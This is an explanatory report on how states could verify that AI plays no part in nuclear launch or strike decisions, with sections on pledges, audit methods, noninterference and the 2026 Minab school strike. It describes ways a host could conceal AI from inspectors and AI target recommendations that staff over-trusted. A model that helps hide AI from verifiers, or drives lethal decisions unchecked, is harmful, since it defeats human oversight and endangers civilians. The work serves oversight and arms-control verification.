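# How to prove that an AI system is not connected to a launch, targeting or other critical decision

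## What it means to prove that AI is absent from a decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, command posts, radio links, procedures and people through which a head of state learns of an attack and sends orders to nuclear forces. Militaries are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in many operations, but most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Some AI companies have also made promises about autonomous weapons. Outsiders mostly have to trust these promises because they cannot see what software a military runs.

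An *absence claim* is a statement that AI plays no part, or no part of a stated kind, in a named decision. The *host* is the party whose system the claim describes. The *verifier* is the party the host has to convince, which may be a rival state, a regulator or the public. To prove an absence claim, the host has to give the verifier reasons to believe it beyond the host's word, usually without revealing secrets that would help an enemy.

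### Two decision pipelines

An order to use force comes near the end of a *decision pipeline* that consists of sensing, assessment, recommendation, authorisation and execution. AI could be used at any of these steps, and its use means something different at each.

Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who once headed the Pentagon's joint AI office, describes the American nuclear decision pipeline in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. The first two go on in peacetime, so part of the pipeline has already run before a crisis starts. Planners choose targets and write the options that a president may have only minutes to read. An AI model that helped sort those targets would have shaped the decision years in advance.

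A launch under attack would go roughly like this. Infrared satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight. AI could classify these signals. Officers at a warning centre then judge whether the attack is real, how big it is and where it is heading. AI could merge the sensor feeds and attach a confidence figure. Next, senior officers bring the president into a conference and set out the options, which AI could have ranked or summarised. The president chooses one and confirms his or her identity with a code. AI would take over this step only if equipment accepted a machine's output in place of the president's order. Finally, command posts transmit a coded message, and crews authenticate it and launch. AI could help route the message or steer the weapon.

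In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, two former US officials discuss several of these entry points. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, suggests that commanders might use a model to identify which targets other weapons have already destroyed. He also imagines a president, decades from now, approving "option 1A" as a whole, after which autonomous systems already in the region find their own targets. A person would clearly have authorised that attack, but machines would have determined much of what it consisted of. No US nuclear delivery system has that kind of autonomy today.

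A conventional air strike passes through the same five steps with different people. A drone or satellite collects images, and analysts search them for vehicles, buildings or individuals. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, already uses computer vision models to pick out objects in imagery. Analysts check a possible target against other intelligence and nominate it. Staff propose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and a lawyer may advise. AI could rank the nominations, match aircraft to targets or estimate the harm. A commander approves the strike. A pilot or drone operator releases the weapon, and its own seeker may guide it for the last few seconds. Afterwards someone assesses the damage, and that assessment helps determine the next targets.

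The strike pipeline is harder to make claims about. No president has given a nuclear launch order since 1945, while a busy air campaign can need many approvals a day from many different officers. An approval that takes seconds may be little more than acceptance of a recommendation on a screen. The two pipelines also share sensors and intelligence. Shanahan worries most that AI in a conventional surveillance system could influence a report that later reaches a nuclear decision-maker, who may not know that AI was involved.

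### Absence, human control and safety

In public discussion, people tend to conflate the claims that AI is absent, that a human decides, and that the system is safe. Each can be true while the others are false.

Human control is usually called *human in the loop*, meaning that the act cannot happen unless a person decides that it should. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the phrase to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon system must require a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human *on* the loop can stop an automated action, but it goes ahead if the person does nothing.

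If a president orders a launch because a model has classified a radar track as an incoming warhead, and picks the option that another model ranked highest, a human has made the decision, but AI was involved in nearly every part of it. Shanahan warns of automation bias in this situation, the tendency to over-trust a machine, which gets worse under stress and time pressure. If engineers instead wire a seismic sensor to a launch circuit through a simple relay, the launch involves neither AI nor a human decision. Long before modern machine learning, Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, to get a launch order out even if an attack had killed the leadership.

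A host that proves AI is absent from a decision provides useful information about one source of error, but does not show that the decision is safe from others. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. The false alarm was dangerous even though people were in the loop and no AI was involved. AI might even help in such a case. Vaddi argues that faster detection could give a president more time to choose prudently. Shanahan accepts that better early warning could be stabilising, although he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI speeds up launch decisions or reduces the human part in them.

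### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association has collected the wording of the main pledges. The last column below compares each with the steps of the pipeline.

| Date | Who | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Authorisation; allows for AI elsewhere in strategic systems |
| August 2022 | US, UK and France, working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review | "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" | Everything critical, from assessment to execution |
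| October 2022 | US, Nuclear Posture Review | a human "in the loop" for the same actions | The same, for starting and for ending nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Authorisation |
| November 2025 | China, arms control white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | No step named |
| February 2026 | India, at the Conference on Disarmament | nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Authorisation |
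| May 2026 | US, report for the NPT review | a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" | Assessment to execution |
| 2026 | Russia, report for the NPT review | human judgment plays "a decisive role" | No step named |

Pakistan has said it supports the principle and has urged the other nuclear states to endorse it. The factsheet lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

The three-power working paper of August 2022 has the widest reach, because "informing" a decision covers the analysts and perhaps the sensors. But as Shanahan points out, the paper never mentions AI. A government could use a model at every step and still keep the promise, as long as a person was also involved in each. Shanahan also reports that US officials put the same sentence on nuclear weapons into a draft of their political declaration on military AI, but it did not appear in the published version.

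The Biden-Xi statement of 16 November 2024 is narrower. It is a sentence that appears in both governments' separate accounts of a meeting, and Vaddi, who worked on it, says, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." Chris McGuire, the other former official in the *ChinaTalk* interview, says it is "profoundly wrong" to summarise the American position as "no AI in NC3", because AI will be very useful in early warning and detection, and only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president. On this view, the United States has claimed that AI is absent from one step of the pipeline and intends to use it in others. The commander of US nuclear forces similarly told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority.

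In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear definition in international law. That objection is fair, though the phrase "a decisive role" is no better defined.

The UN General Assembly directly addressed AI in nuclear command systems for the first time in resolution 80/23 of 1 December, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks states to tell relevant forums about their measures, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The text doesn't define control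 or oversight, and it gives nobody the job of checking whether states comply.

Even so, every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The committee vote on 6 November was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly voted 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations record of the session. The nine included Russia, along with the United States, Britain and France, whose own pledges the resolution cites with approval or something close to it.

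The diplomatic statements made in 2026 have added no detail. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that the NPT review conference ended with no agreed outcome and that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), comes from a television interview, not a joint text. The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement because it goes beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control"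 and nobody has said which actions are "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, reported that a declaration issued by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin at the same gathering promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no time frame.

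At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The Arms Control Association concluded in July 2026 that there were no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to enforce the principle. The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" would not solve this problem even if every government adopted it, because it concerns an operator who selects and authorises targets and does not cover an officer who passes on a threat assessment that a model wrote. Under the broader pledges, that officer's work is part of "informing" the decision.

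### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A claim that AI is absent from a decision covers every component, link and input in the pipeline for as long as the claim is supposed to hold, so a single counterexample refutes it. Inspecting one computer and finding no AI rules out only that computer. Proving that AI is present takes one good piece of evidence, such as a model on a server or an engineer who admits to installing it.

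Inspecting only a sample of systems can miss a forbidden model. Suppose exactly one of the *N* systems in a pipeline contains such a model, and inspectors choose *k* systems at random and always recognise AI when they see it. The probability that they miss it is 1 − *k*/*N*. Shanahan reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. With *N* = 100 and *k* = 20, the inspectors would find no AI four times out of five, even though the pipeline contains it. Inspecting all 100 would settle the question for those systems on that day, if the list was complete. But Shanahan notes, in discussing neighbouring intelligence networks, that even careful official descriptions leave a great deal out.

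Absence is harder to prove for software than for a missile silo, which takes years to dig and can be photographed by satellite. A trained model is a file that can run on a computer without changing how the computer looks from outside, and a technician can delete it before a visit and copy it back afterwards. Its output may be a number in a field or a paragraph in a briefing, and neither necessarily shows where it came from. A verifier therefore has to ask both whether AI is there now and how quickly the host could put it back.

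The host may also be wrong about its own system. If an analyst in another agency used a language model to summarise intercepts, the officials who sign the absence claim could be sincere but mistaken. Shanahan recommends that US leaders require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options, which suggests that they can't currently count on knowing about it.

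Proof is still possible, because the host can choose what to claim. No one can check the claim that AI has no influence on the president, but inspectors can test the claim that a launch circuit closes only when two people turn two keys, because it describes how a piece of equipment works. If that claim is true, a machine cannot close the circuit alone. Claims of absence range from this narrow kind to the claim that AI did not even help write the software, and broader claims need more evidence.

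### Why a host might want proof, or prefer doubt

A nuclear state has a selfish reason to show that humans make its launch decisions. Shanahan argues that the perception that a state is handing nuclear decisions to AI could be destabilising even if it is wrong. A rival that expects a machine to fire on a false alarm has more reason to strike early in a crisis, or to automate its own forces in response. Credible proof would remove that fear, which would benefit the state as much as its rival.

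Secrecy is an obstacle to such proof. Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret", and a verifier who learned enough about a launch system to rule out AI would also learn where to attack it. Doubt can also have deterrent value, because an enemy who half believes that retaliation is automatic may hesitate to try to kill the leadership first. A state whose systems are free of AI might not want to reveal that it is behind. Some governments also don't want to limit their future choices. When the US delegation voted against the Assembly's companion resolution on military AI in general, it warned, in Klare's account, of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

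## Declaring the boundary: which uses of AI count

A host proving an absence claim must first write down exactly what it is claiming. The *declared boundary* is its written list of the systems, links and people that make up the decision pipeline. Inspectors will test the claim against this list, so vague wording could let the host satisfy the wording of its claim and still use AI.

### What a declaration has to contain

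The declaration needs a definition of AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, defined it broadly as a computer's ability to do tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop with 30 specialists, uses that definition and counts software that follows programmed rules as "classic AI".

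By this standard, a rule-based warning system from the 1980s counts as AI. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Soviet Oko system, which falsely indicated an American missile attack in 1983, as partially automated. Its computers did some of the judging that a person would otherwise have done. A narrower definition would cover only software that gets its behaviour from training data, as neural networks do, and would exclude Oko.

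Under the broad definition, almost every modern warning system contains AI, and few hosts could claim that theirs doesn't. The narrow definition is easy to evade. A host could train a neural network, record its output for every combination of inputs, and install those outputs as a fixed table, which would contain no trained model. A safer approach is to list every component that classifies, estimates, ranks or recommends, whatever the technique, and to mark the ones whose rules or settings came from data. The two sides could then disagree about whether something like Oko counts as AI, but both would know that it is there.

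The declaration also has to name the function it covers. "Nuclear command" is too ambiguous because countries use the term differently. Su and colleagues explain that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in China refers mainly to the software used in technical command-and-control systems, while the American term covers the infrastructure for all five functions of nuclear command. If both governments declared their NC3 free of AI, they would be making different claims. A clearer declaration names an act with a beginning and an end, such as turning a president's order into a message that launch crews will accept as valid. For an air strike, the host has to say whether the act ends when the weapon leaves the aircraft or when it hits, because the weapon's guidance software falls inside the boundary only in the second case.

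The verifier next needs an inventory that gives each system's identifier, location, owner, supplier and software version. It should include backups, since the host could switch to one after an inspection. It should also list the posts held by people whose judgments feed into the decision. The inventory would be long. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop said the US nuclear command network has over 200 separate acquisition programmes.

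An interface is any route by which information enters or leaves one of these systems, including memory sticks, printed briefings and phone calls as well as cables and radio links. For each interface, the declaration should state what passes through, in which direction, and whether anyone records how the content was made. The architecture audit then traces the technical links.

A host cannot list everything that might affect a decision, so it also has to state what it excludes. It might exclude, for example, the machine-learning weather forecasts that planners use, or the news that a president reads. These exclusions may be reasonable, but the verifier can only object to them if they are written down, and it cannot tell whether the host forgot or hid a feed that is missing from the declaration.

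Finally, the host has to report new software versions, data feeds, links and suppliers, with a deadline for each kind of report. The American targeting software in the Iran war shows how fast a declaration can go out of date. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the Maven targeting system in late 2024. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic and brought in other companies, including OpenAI. A declaration from early 2024 would have been wrong within a year, and one that named Claude as the only language model would have needed correcting after the Pentagon changed suppliers.

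### Four strengths of claim

Once the boundary is clear, the host can choose how much to claim about what is inside it. The table uses the example of a strike on an enemy radar station to show how an arrangement can satisfy one claim but not the next.

| Claim | An arrangement that satisfies it | Why the arrangement fails the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI authority:** AI neither authorises nor executes the act | A model picks the target and loads its coordinates into the launcher, which fires only if an officer approves | A technical link carries the model's output into the launcher |
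| **No machine path:** no technical link carries AI output into the authorising or executing equipment | The model's suggestion appears on a separate screen, and the officer types the coordinates into an isolated console | The officer relies on the model's suggestion |
| **No AI information:** AI produced nothing that the human decider relies on | Analysts study the images themselves and write the assessment that the officer reads, but a contractor used an AI coding assistant to build their image viewer | AI wrote some of the software in the pipeline |
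| **No AI in development:** AI did not design, write or test the software | Programmers wrote and tested all of the software by hand | This is the strongest of the four claims |

The stronger claims don't imply the weaker ones. Suppose an officer chooses the radar station using only human reports, and a model then calculates the missile's route and sends it straight to the launcher. The officer relied on nothing produced by AI in choosing the target, but there is a machine path from the model to the launcher. A host that makes a stronger claim should therefore state that the claim includes all the weaker ones.

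The declaration should also say whether "authority" includes the power to stop an act. Suppose a launcher fires only if an officer approves and a model also confirms the target. There is a human in the loop, because the launcher can't fire without the officer's approval, but the model can block the officer. Whether the model has authority therefore depends on the definition.

The national pledges on nuclear weapons, including those that mention "informing" a decision, go no further than promising no AI authority. Anthropic's ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons is about as strong. None of these promises rules out a machine path. A government could keep all of them even if a model filled in every field of an order and a person then approved it.

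For much new software, a host can no longer credibly claim that no AI was used in development. Programmers routinely use AI to write, review and test code. Even a military team that bans such tools will probably build on operating systems and open-source libraries whose maintainers accept AI-written changes, and finished code doesn't reliably show whether a person or an AI wrote it. A host could honestly make that claim about software that it finished before coding assistants became common in the early 2020s and has maintained by hand ever since. Parts of the American nuclear system might qualify, since the Federation of American Scientists reports that much of it is too old to run modern AI, but fewer will as the system is modernised. For new software, a host could instead promise that named engineers reviewed every line, but this is a claim about quality, and AI could still have written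 the code.

### AI in nuclear warning systems today

Participants in the February 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that AI was already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing (extracting information from raw sensor data). The clearest example in the workshop summary is rule-based software that combines data from several American command centres for early warning. According to the summary, the United States is probably exploring machine learning for some tasks, but it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI, the kind that writes text.

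The meeting was unclassified, so this is better evidence that some AI is present than that more advanced AI is absent. Su and colleagues sort the existing and potential uses into strategic warning, targeting, and decision support such as data analysis, but they don't say which states already use AI for which purpose.

The workshop participants considered early warning a low-stakes use and worried more about planning, targeting and advice to leaders. That ranking is open to question, because the 1983 false alarm came from an early-warning system.

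The United States therefore could not truthfully claim that a nuclear decision used no information from AI if AI is defined broadly. Under the narrow definition the claim might be true, but outsiders have no way to tell.

### How AI reaches a decision through people and shared data

A model can affect a decision without any link to the equipment that carries it out. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Its writers had used AI to produce it, and the military had already started planning a response when the report was found to be false. It would have looked like any other intelligence report to the officers working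 on those plans.

Shared databases can hide AI's contribution for longer. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the main American database of possible targets. Each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping it current, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). If a model suggests an entry and an analyst accepts it, later users may see only a number, a location and a description. One round of AI output can also help shape the next. Klare reports that after an attack, Maven can review the damage reports and automatically draw up new target lists.

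To support a claim of no AI information, a host therefore has to record the *provenance* of each item, meaning which people and software produced it. It also has to say how far back the record goes. For example, an analyst may write an assessment by hand from a report based on a machine translation of an intercepted call. If the claim covered every earlier source, hardly any host could prove it. A host could instead promise that AI produced neither the assessment nor any report it cites directly. That claim would not cover the translation, but the verifier would at least know that.

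The value of a human approval depends on how people treat a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and participants' confidence in their own ability also made a difference. If military staff behave the same way, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse.

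*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a second set of experiments, with stakes closer to those of a strike. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, said which it was, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

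Neither study's participants were officers making real decisions, and training or personal responsibility might make people more careful. The robot's advice was also worthless, and people who work with such a system every day might learn not to trust it. But the results show why proof of human approval supports only the claim of no AI authority. All of Holbrook's participants made the final decision themselves, yet the machine's advice changed many of their decisions.

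### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 175 or more. The school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base for about a decade.

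The American campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, the system grew out of Project Maven and speeds up several steps of a strike by suggesting targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage.

Accounts differ on Claude's role in Maven. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and doesn't recommend targets directly. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Listing Maven as a single system in an inventory would not resolve this disagreement, because the platform contains several models as well as ordinary software.

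The Washington Post reported on 11 March that the school building had been on an American target list. One source said it was listed as a factory. US Central Command (Centcom), which was running the war, would not say whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation. On the same day its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that the campaign as a whole used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. News reports also described a preliminary military inquiry that blamed out-of-date targeting data. Officials told the New York Times, as quoted by Klare, that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

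In a letter of 12 March to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and more than a hundred other members of Congress asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. They also asked what role AI played in the wider campaign and at what point humans reviewed its output. The United States had by then opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

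*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made the most detailed case against blaming AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from lists that analysts had compiled over decades. Those analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Reviewers would have checked the list again in the last day or two before the strike. They could have asked for software to compare old and new images, so on this account AI might have prevented the strike, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked.

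**April to July** The lawmakers called the reply they received "completely unacceptable" and said that Hegseth was refusing to answer questions (Office of Congressman Jason Crow, *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm*, 2026). In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the strike in June. He said that the company had no access to the military's systems and didn't know exactly how its models had been used, but that he thought the principle of a human making the final decision "was obeyed here" (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Next Web objected that he couldn't know this without knowing how Claude had been used. That objection is largely right. Amodei could believe the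 military's general statements about human approval, but he had no independent evidence about this target.

By then senators were trying to force the release of the inquiry by blocking the defence secretary's travel budget (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In late June Donald Trump had said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." On 13 July a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, organised by Kirsten Gillibrand, cited press reports that investigators had submitted their findings in April. According to those reports, an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but had entered the remark in a tool not connected to the main target database. The senators also mentioned claims that staff had ignored warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings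 from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the Pentagon's reply that the investigation was still going on.

On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

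That month a Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to AI than the March reports had. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, which came from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered the attack or carried it out.

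In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Jason Crow, who co-wrote the March letter, had asked for a publication date by 26 October. As of 23 October the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor announced a date. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that day that he believed a person had made the final decision.

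### What the United States could have claimed about Minab

The official record contains little about AI's part in the strike. Cooper confirmed that AI tools supported the campaign and said that humans made the final decisions. The UN mission made findings about who was responsible and whether the attack was a crime. Accounts of the stale database, the 2019 note, Maven's recommendation and the staff's trust in it come from press reports, most of which cite unnamed sources.

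These reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. Analysts could have listed the site years earlier and failed to correct the entry, and Maven could then have recommended the site from the same bad data. In that case the original error was human, but AI was still involved in the decision. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the review, so they were probably better informed than the former officials who spoke in March, but the review itself would be much stronger evidence than either group's account.

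Four different questions about AI's role were therefore mixed together in the public argument.

The United States could probably have claimed **no AI authority**. Pentagon policy requires humans to select targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. To prove the claim for this strike, the Pentagon would have to show who approved the school as a target, when, and that no weapon could have been fired without that approval. It has not publicly named that person. A record of how long the review took would also help show how closely anyone had looked. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Because several people shared the work and many approvals came before the war, this rate doesn't show how long an officer had for each target, but it explains why critics want more than a signature. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by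 AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' concern that the humans behind such systems may be unable to keep up.

The claim of **no machine path** looks doubtful. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that commanders could go from identifying a target to planning and "actioning" it in one system, with a few clicks. He was speaking generally at a company event, and the final command to the missile may well have travelled through separate equipment. A trace of the coordinates for this strike, from the target database to the missile's guidance system, would settle the question and show where a person retyped them, if anyone did.

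No public evidence supports a claim of **no AI in development**, and the Pentagon had little reason to make that claim about software it bought for its AI.

The actual dispute was over the claim of **no AI information**. If Bloomberg's account is right, the claim would have been false. If the site instead came from an old list compiled by people, the claim could still have been false, because Maven also ranked targets by importance, according to the Washington Post. The history of the school's database entry would show who or what created it and every later review. Maven's logs would show whether it recommended or ranked the site, with which models, and what the approving officer saw on screen.

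The lawmakers asked whether AI was used "to identify" the school as a target. Even a full answer to that question might have misled them. A Pentagon official could have answered no because an analyst had listed the site decades before, even if Maven had ranked it first that morning. The lawmakers needed to ask separately whether AI was used to add the target to the list, recommend it, rank it or check it.

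Checking may soon be the hardest of these to keep free of AI. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Centcom responded to the strike by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. This could well prevent another such mistake, since software can compare far more images than analysts can. But an officer who relies on a model to confirm that a building is not a school is using AI information, even if people found the target and wrote the entire case for attacking it.

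## Auditing the architecture for paths from AI to the decision

A verifier can check the claim that there is no machine path largely by studying how the host's equipment is connected. In an *architecture audit*, auditors work out which components in the decision pipeline can affect which others, and look for any route by which AI output could reach the equipment that authorises or executes the act.

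### How an audit proceeds

The auditors start by comparing the host's inventory with the physical equipment. Finding each machine on the list confirms that the declared machines exist. To find machines that the host left out, the auditors also have to check that each machine in the room is on the list.

Next they draw every link. They work from the sockets, cables and antennas they can see, because the host's own diagram shows only what its designers intended. They also include empty ports, since someone could plug in a device later. Some links are easy to miss because people don't usually think of them as data connections, such as a file server that two machines share or a laptop that updates both.

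The auditors then trace backwards from the authorising equipment. They list everything that feeds into it directly, then everything that feeds into those components, and continue until the list stops growing. A computer can do this from the drawing almost instantly, even for thousands of components. Tracing backwards is safer than starting from the known AI models, because the host may not know where all its AI is. The resulting list includes every component that could affect the decision, whether or not anyone has labelled it as AI.

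Finally, the auditors test whether components that the drawing shows as separate really are. They can send a distinctive signal from one component, such as coordinates in the middle of an ocean, and watch for it at the other. They can also disconnect the AI, repeat a scripted drill and check whether the authorising equipment behaves differently.

### A seven-part example

Consider a simplified launch system made up of a sensor, an AI fusion model that combines the sensor's detections, a display, an officer, an authorising console, a key switch and a launcher. The auditors find these links:

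| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | AI fusion model | Raw detections |
| AI fusion model | Display | Position and type of the supposed target |
| AI fusion model | Authorising console | Coordinates, which fill in automatically |
| Display | Officer | Whatever the officer reads |
| Officer | Authorising console | Typed entries and approval |
| Officer | Key switch | The turn of a key |
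| Authorising console | Key switch | The launch order |
| Key switch | Launcher | The launch order, while the switch is closed |

The auditors trace back from the launcher and find that all six other parts can affect it. They then test the claim that no machine path connects the model to the launcher by deleting the officer from the drawing and tracing again. The claim is false because the launcher depends on the key switch, which depends on the console, which depends on the model.

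Suppose the host now removes the link from the model to the console, so that the officer has to type in the coordinates. If the auditors leave the officer out of the trace, it stops at the console, so there is no machine path. If they include the officer, the trace shows that the model can still affect the console through the display and the officer, and people often defer to a machine's advice. The claim of no AI information would therefore still be false.

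Cutting the link also reduces the auditors' remaining work. They still need to examine the console's software and any electronics in the key switch and launcher, but for this claim they can ignore what happens inside the model.

Suppose a technician uses one laptop to update both the model's server and the console. A file could travel from the server to the laptop and on to the console, restoring the machine path. Having a person carry the laptop doesn't prevent this, because the technician never sees most of what it holds, unlike the officer, who can read the coordinates and refuse to type them. Auditors should therefore treat laptops, memory sticks and scanners that read codes off the display as machine links.

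### Noninterference

Tracing shows where components connect, but not whether a connection has any effect. A shared power supply may be harmless, while two programs on one computer may affect each other without a cable between them. Auditors need an exact definition of "no effect" to settle such cases.

Computer scientists have had one since Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced *noninterference*. Applied to the example, it works as follows. Let *w* be a sequence of inputs to the whole system, each labelled with the component or person that supplied it. Let *purge*(*w*) be the same sequence with all the AI's inputs removed, and let *out*(*w*) be what the console puts out after the sequence *w*. The AI does not interfere with the console if, for every possible sequence *w*,

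*out*(*w*) = *out*(*purge*(*w*)).

For example, the officer types target 37, the model sends target 42, and the officer presses "confirm". The purged sequence contains only the officer's two actions. If the console issues an order for target 37 with both the full and the purged sequence, this sequence passes. If the model's message overwrites the officer's entry, the console issues an order for 42 with the full sequence and 37 with the purged one, and that single difference refutes the claim.

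According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, noninterference became a formal basis for military secrecy rules. There, the aim is to stop a secret part of a system from affecting what a less trusted user sees. An absence claim can use the same mathematics, with the AI in place of the secret part and the console in place of the user.

The definition of noninterference covers the machines but not the officer. Purging removes the AI's inputs and leaves the officer's unchanged, so it compares two histories in which the officer types the same things. But if the model had displayed nothing, the officer might have typed a different target or nothing at all. A system could therefore satisfy noninterference even if the officer copied every order from the model's display. To include the officer, the auditors would need a complete account of what he or she would have done after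 every possible display, which nobody can write.

The words "for every possible sequence" also make the property hard to test. Suppose a console ignores everything the model sends except one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, and auditors trying a million a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. They also can't detect interference by watching a single run, as they could a crash, because it appears only when they compare two runs. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* explains that this kind of security can't be defined by forbidding certain behaviours. It also warns that a design can have a security property that the finished program lacks.

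For these reasons, strong evidence of noninterference usually requires a mathematical proof. Purdue's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the 1982 paper, distinguishes a model, which describes what the system does, from a policy, which states what it is supposed to do. The proof shows that the model satisfies the policy. If the model omits the technician's laptop, the claim of noninterference can be false even though the proof is valid.

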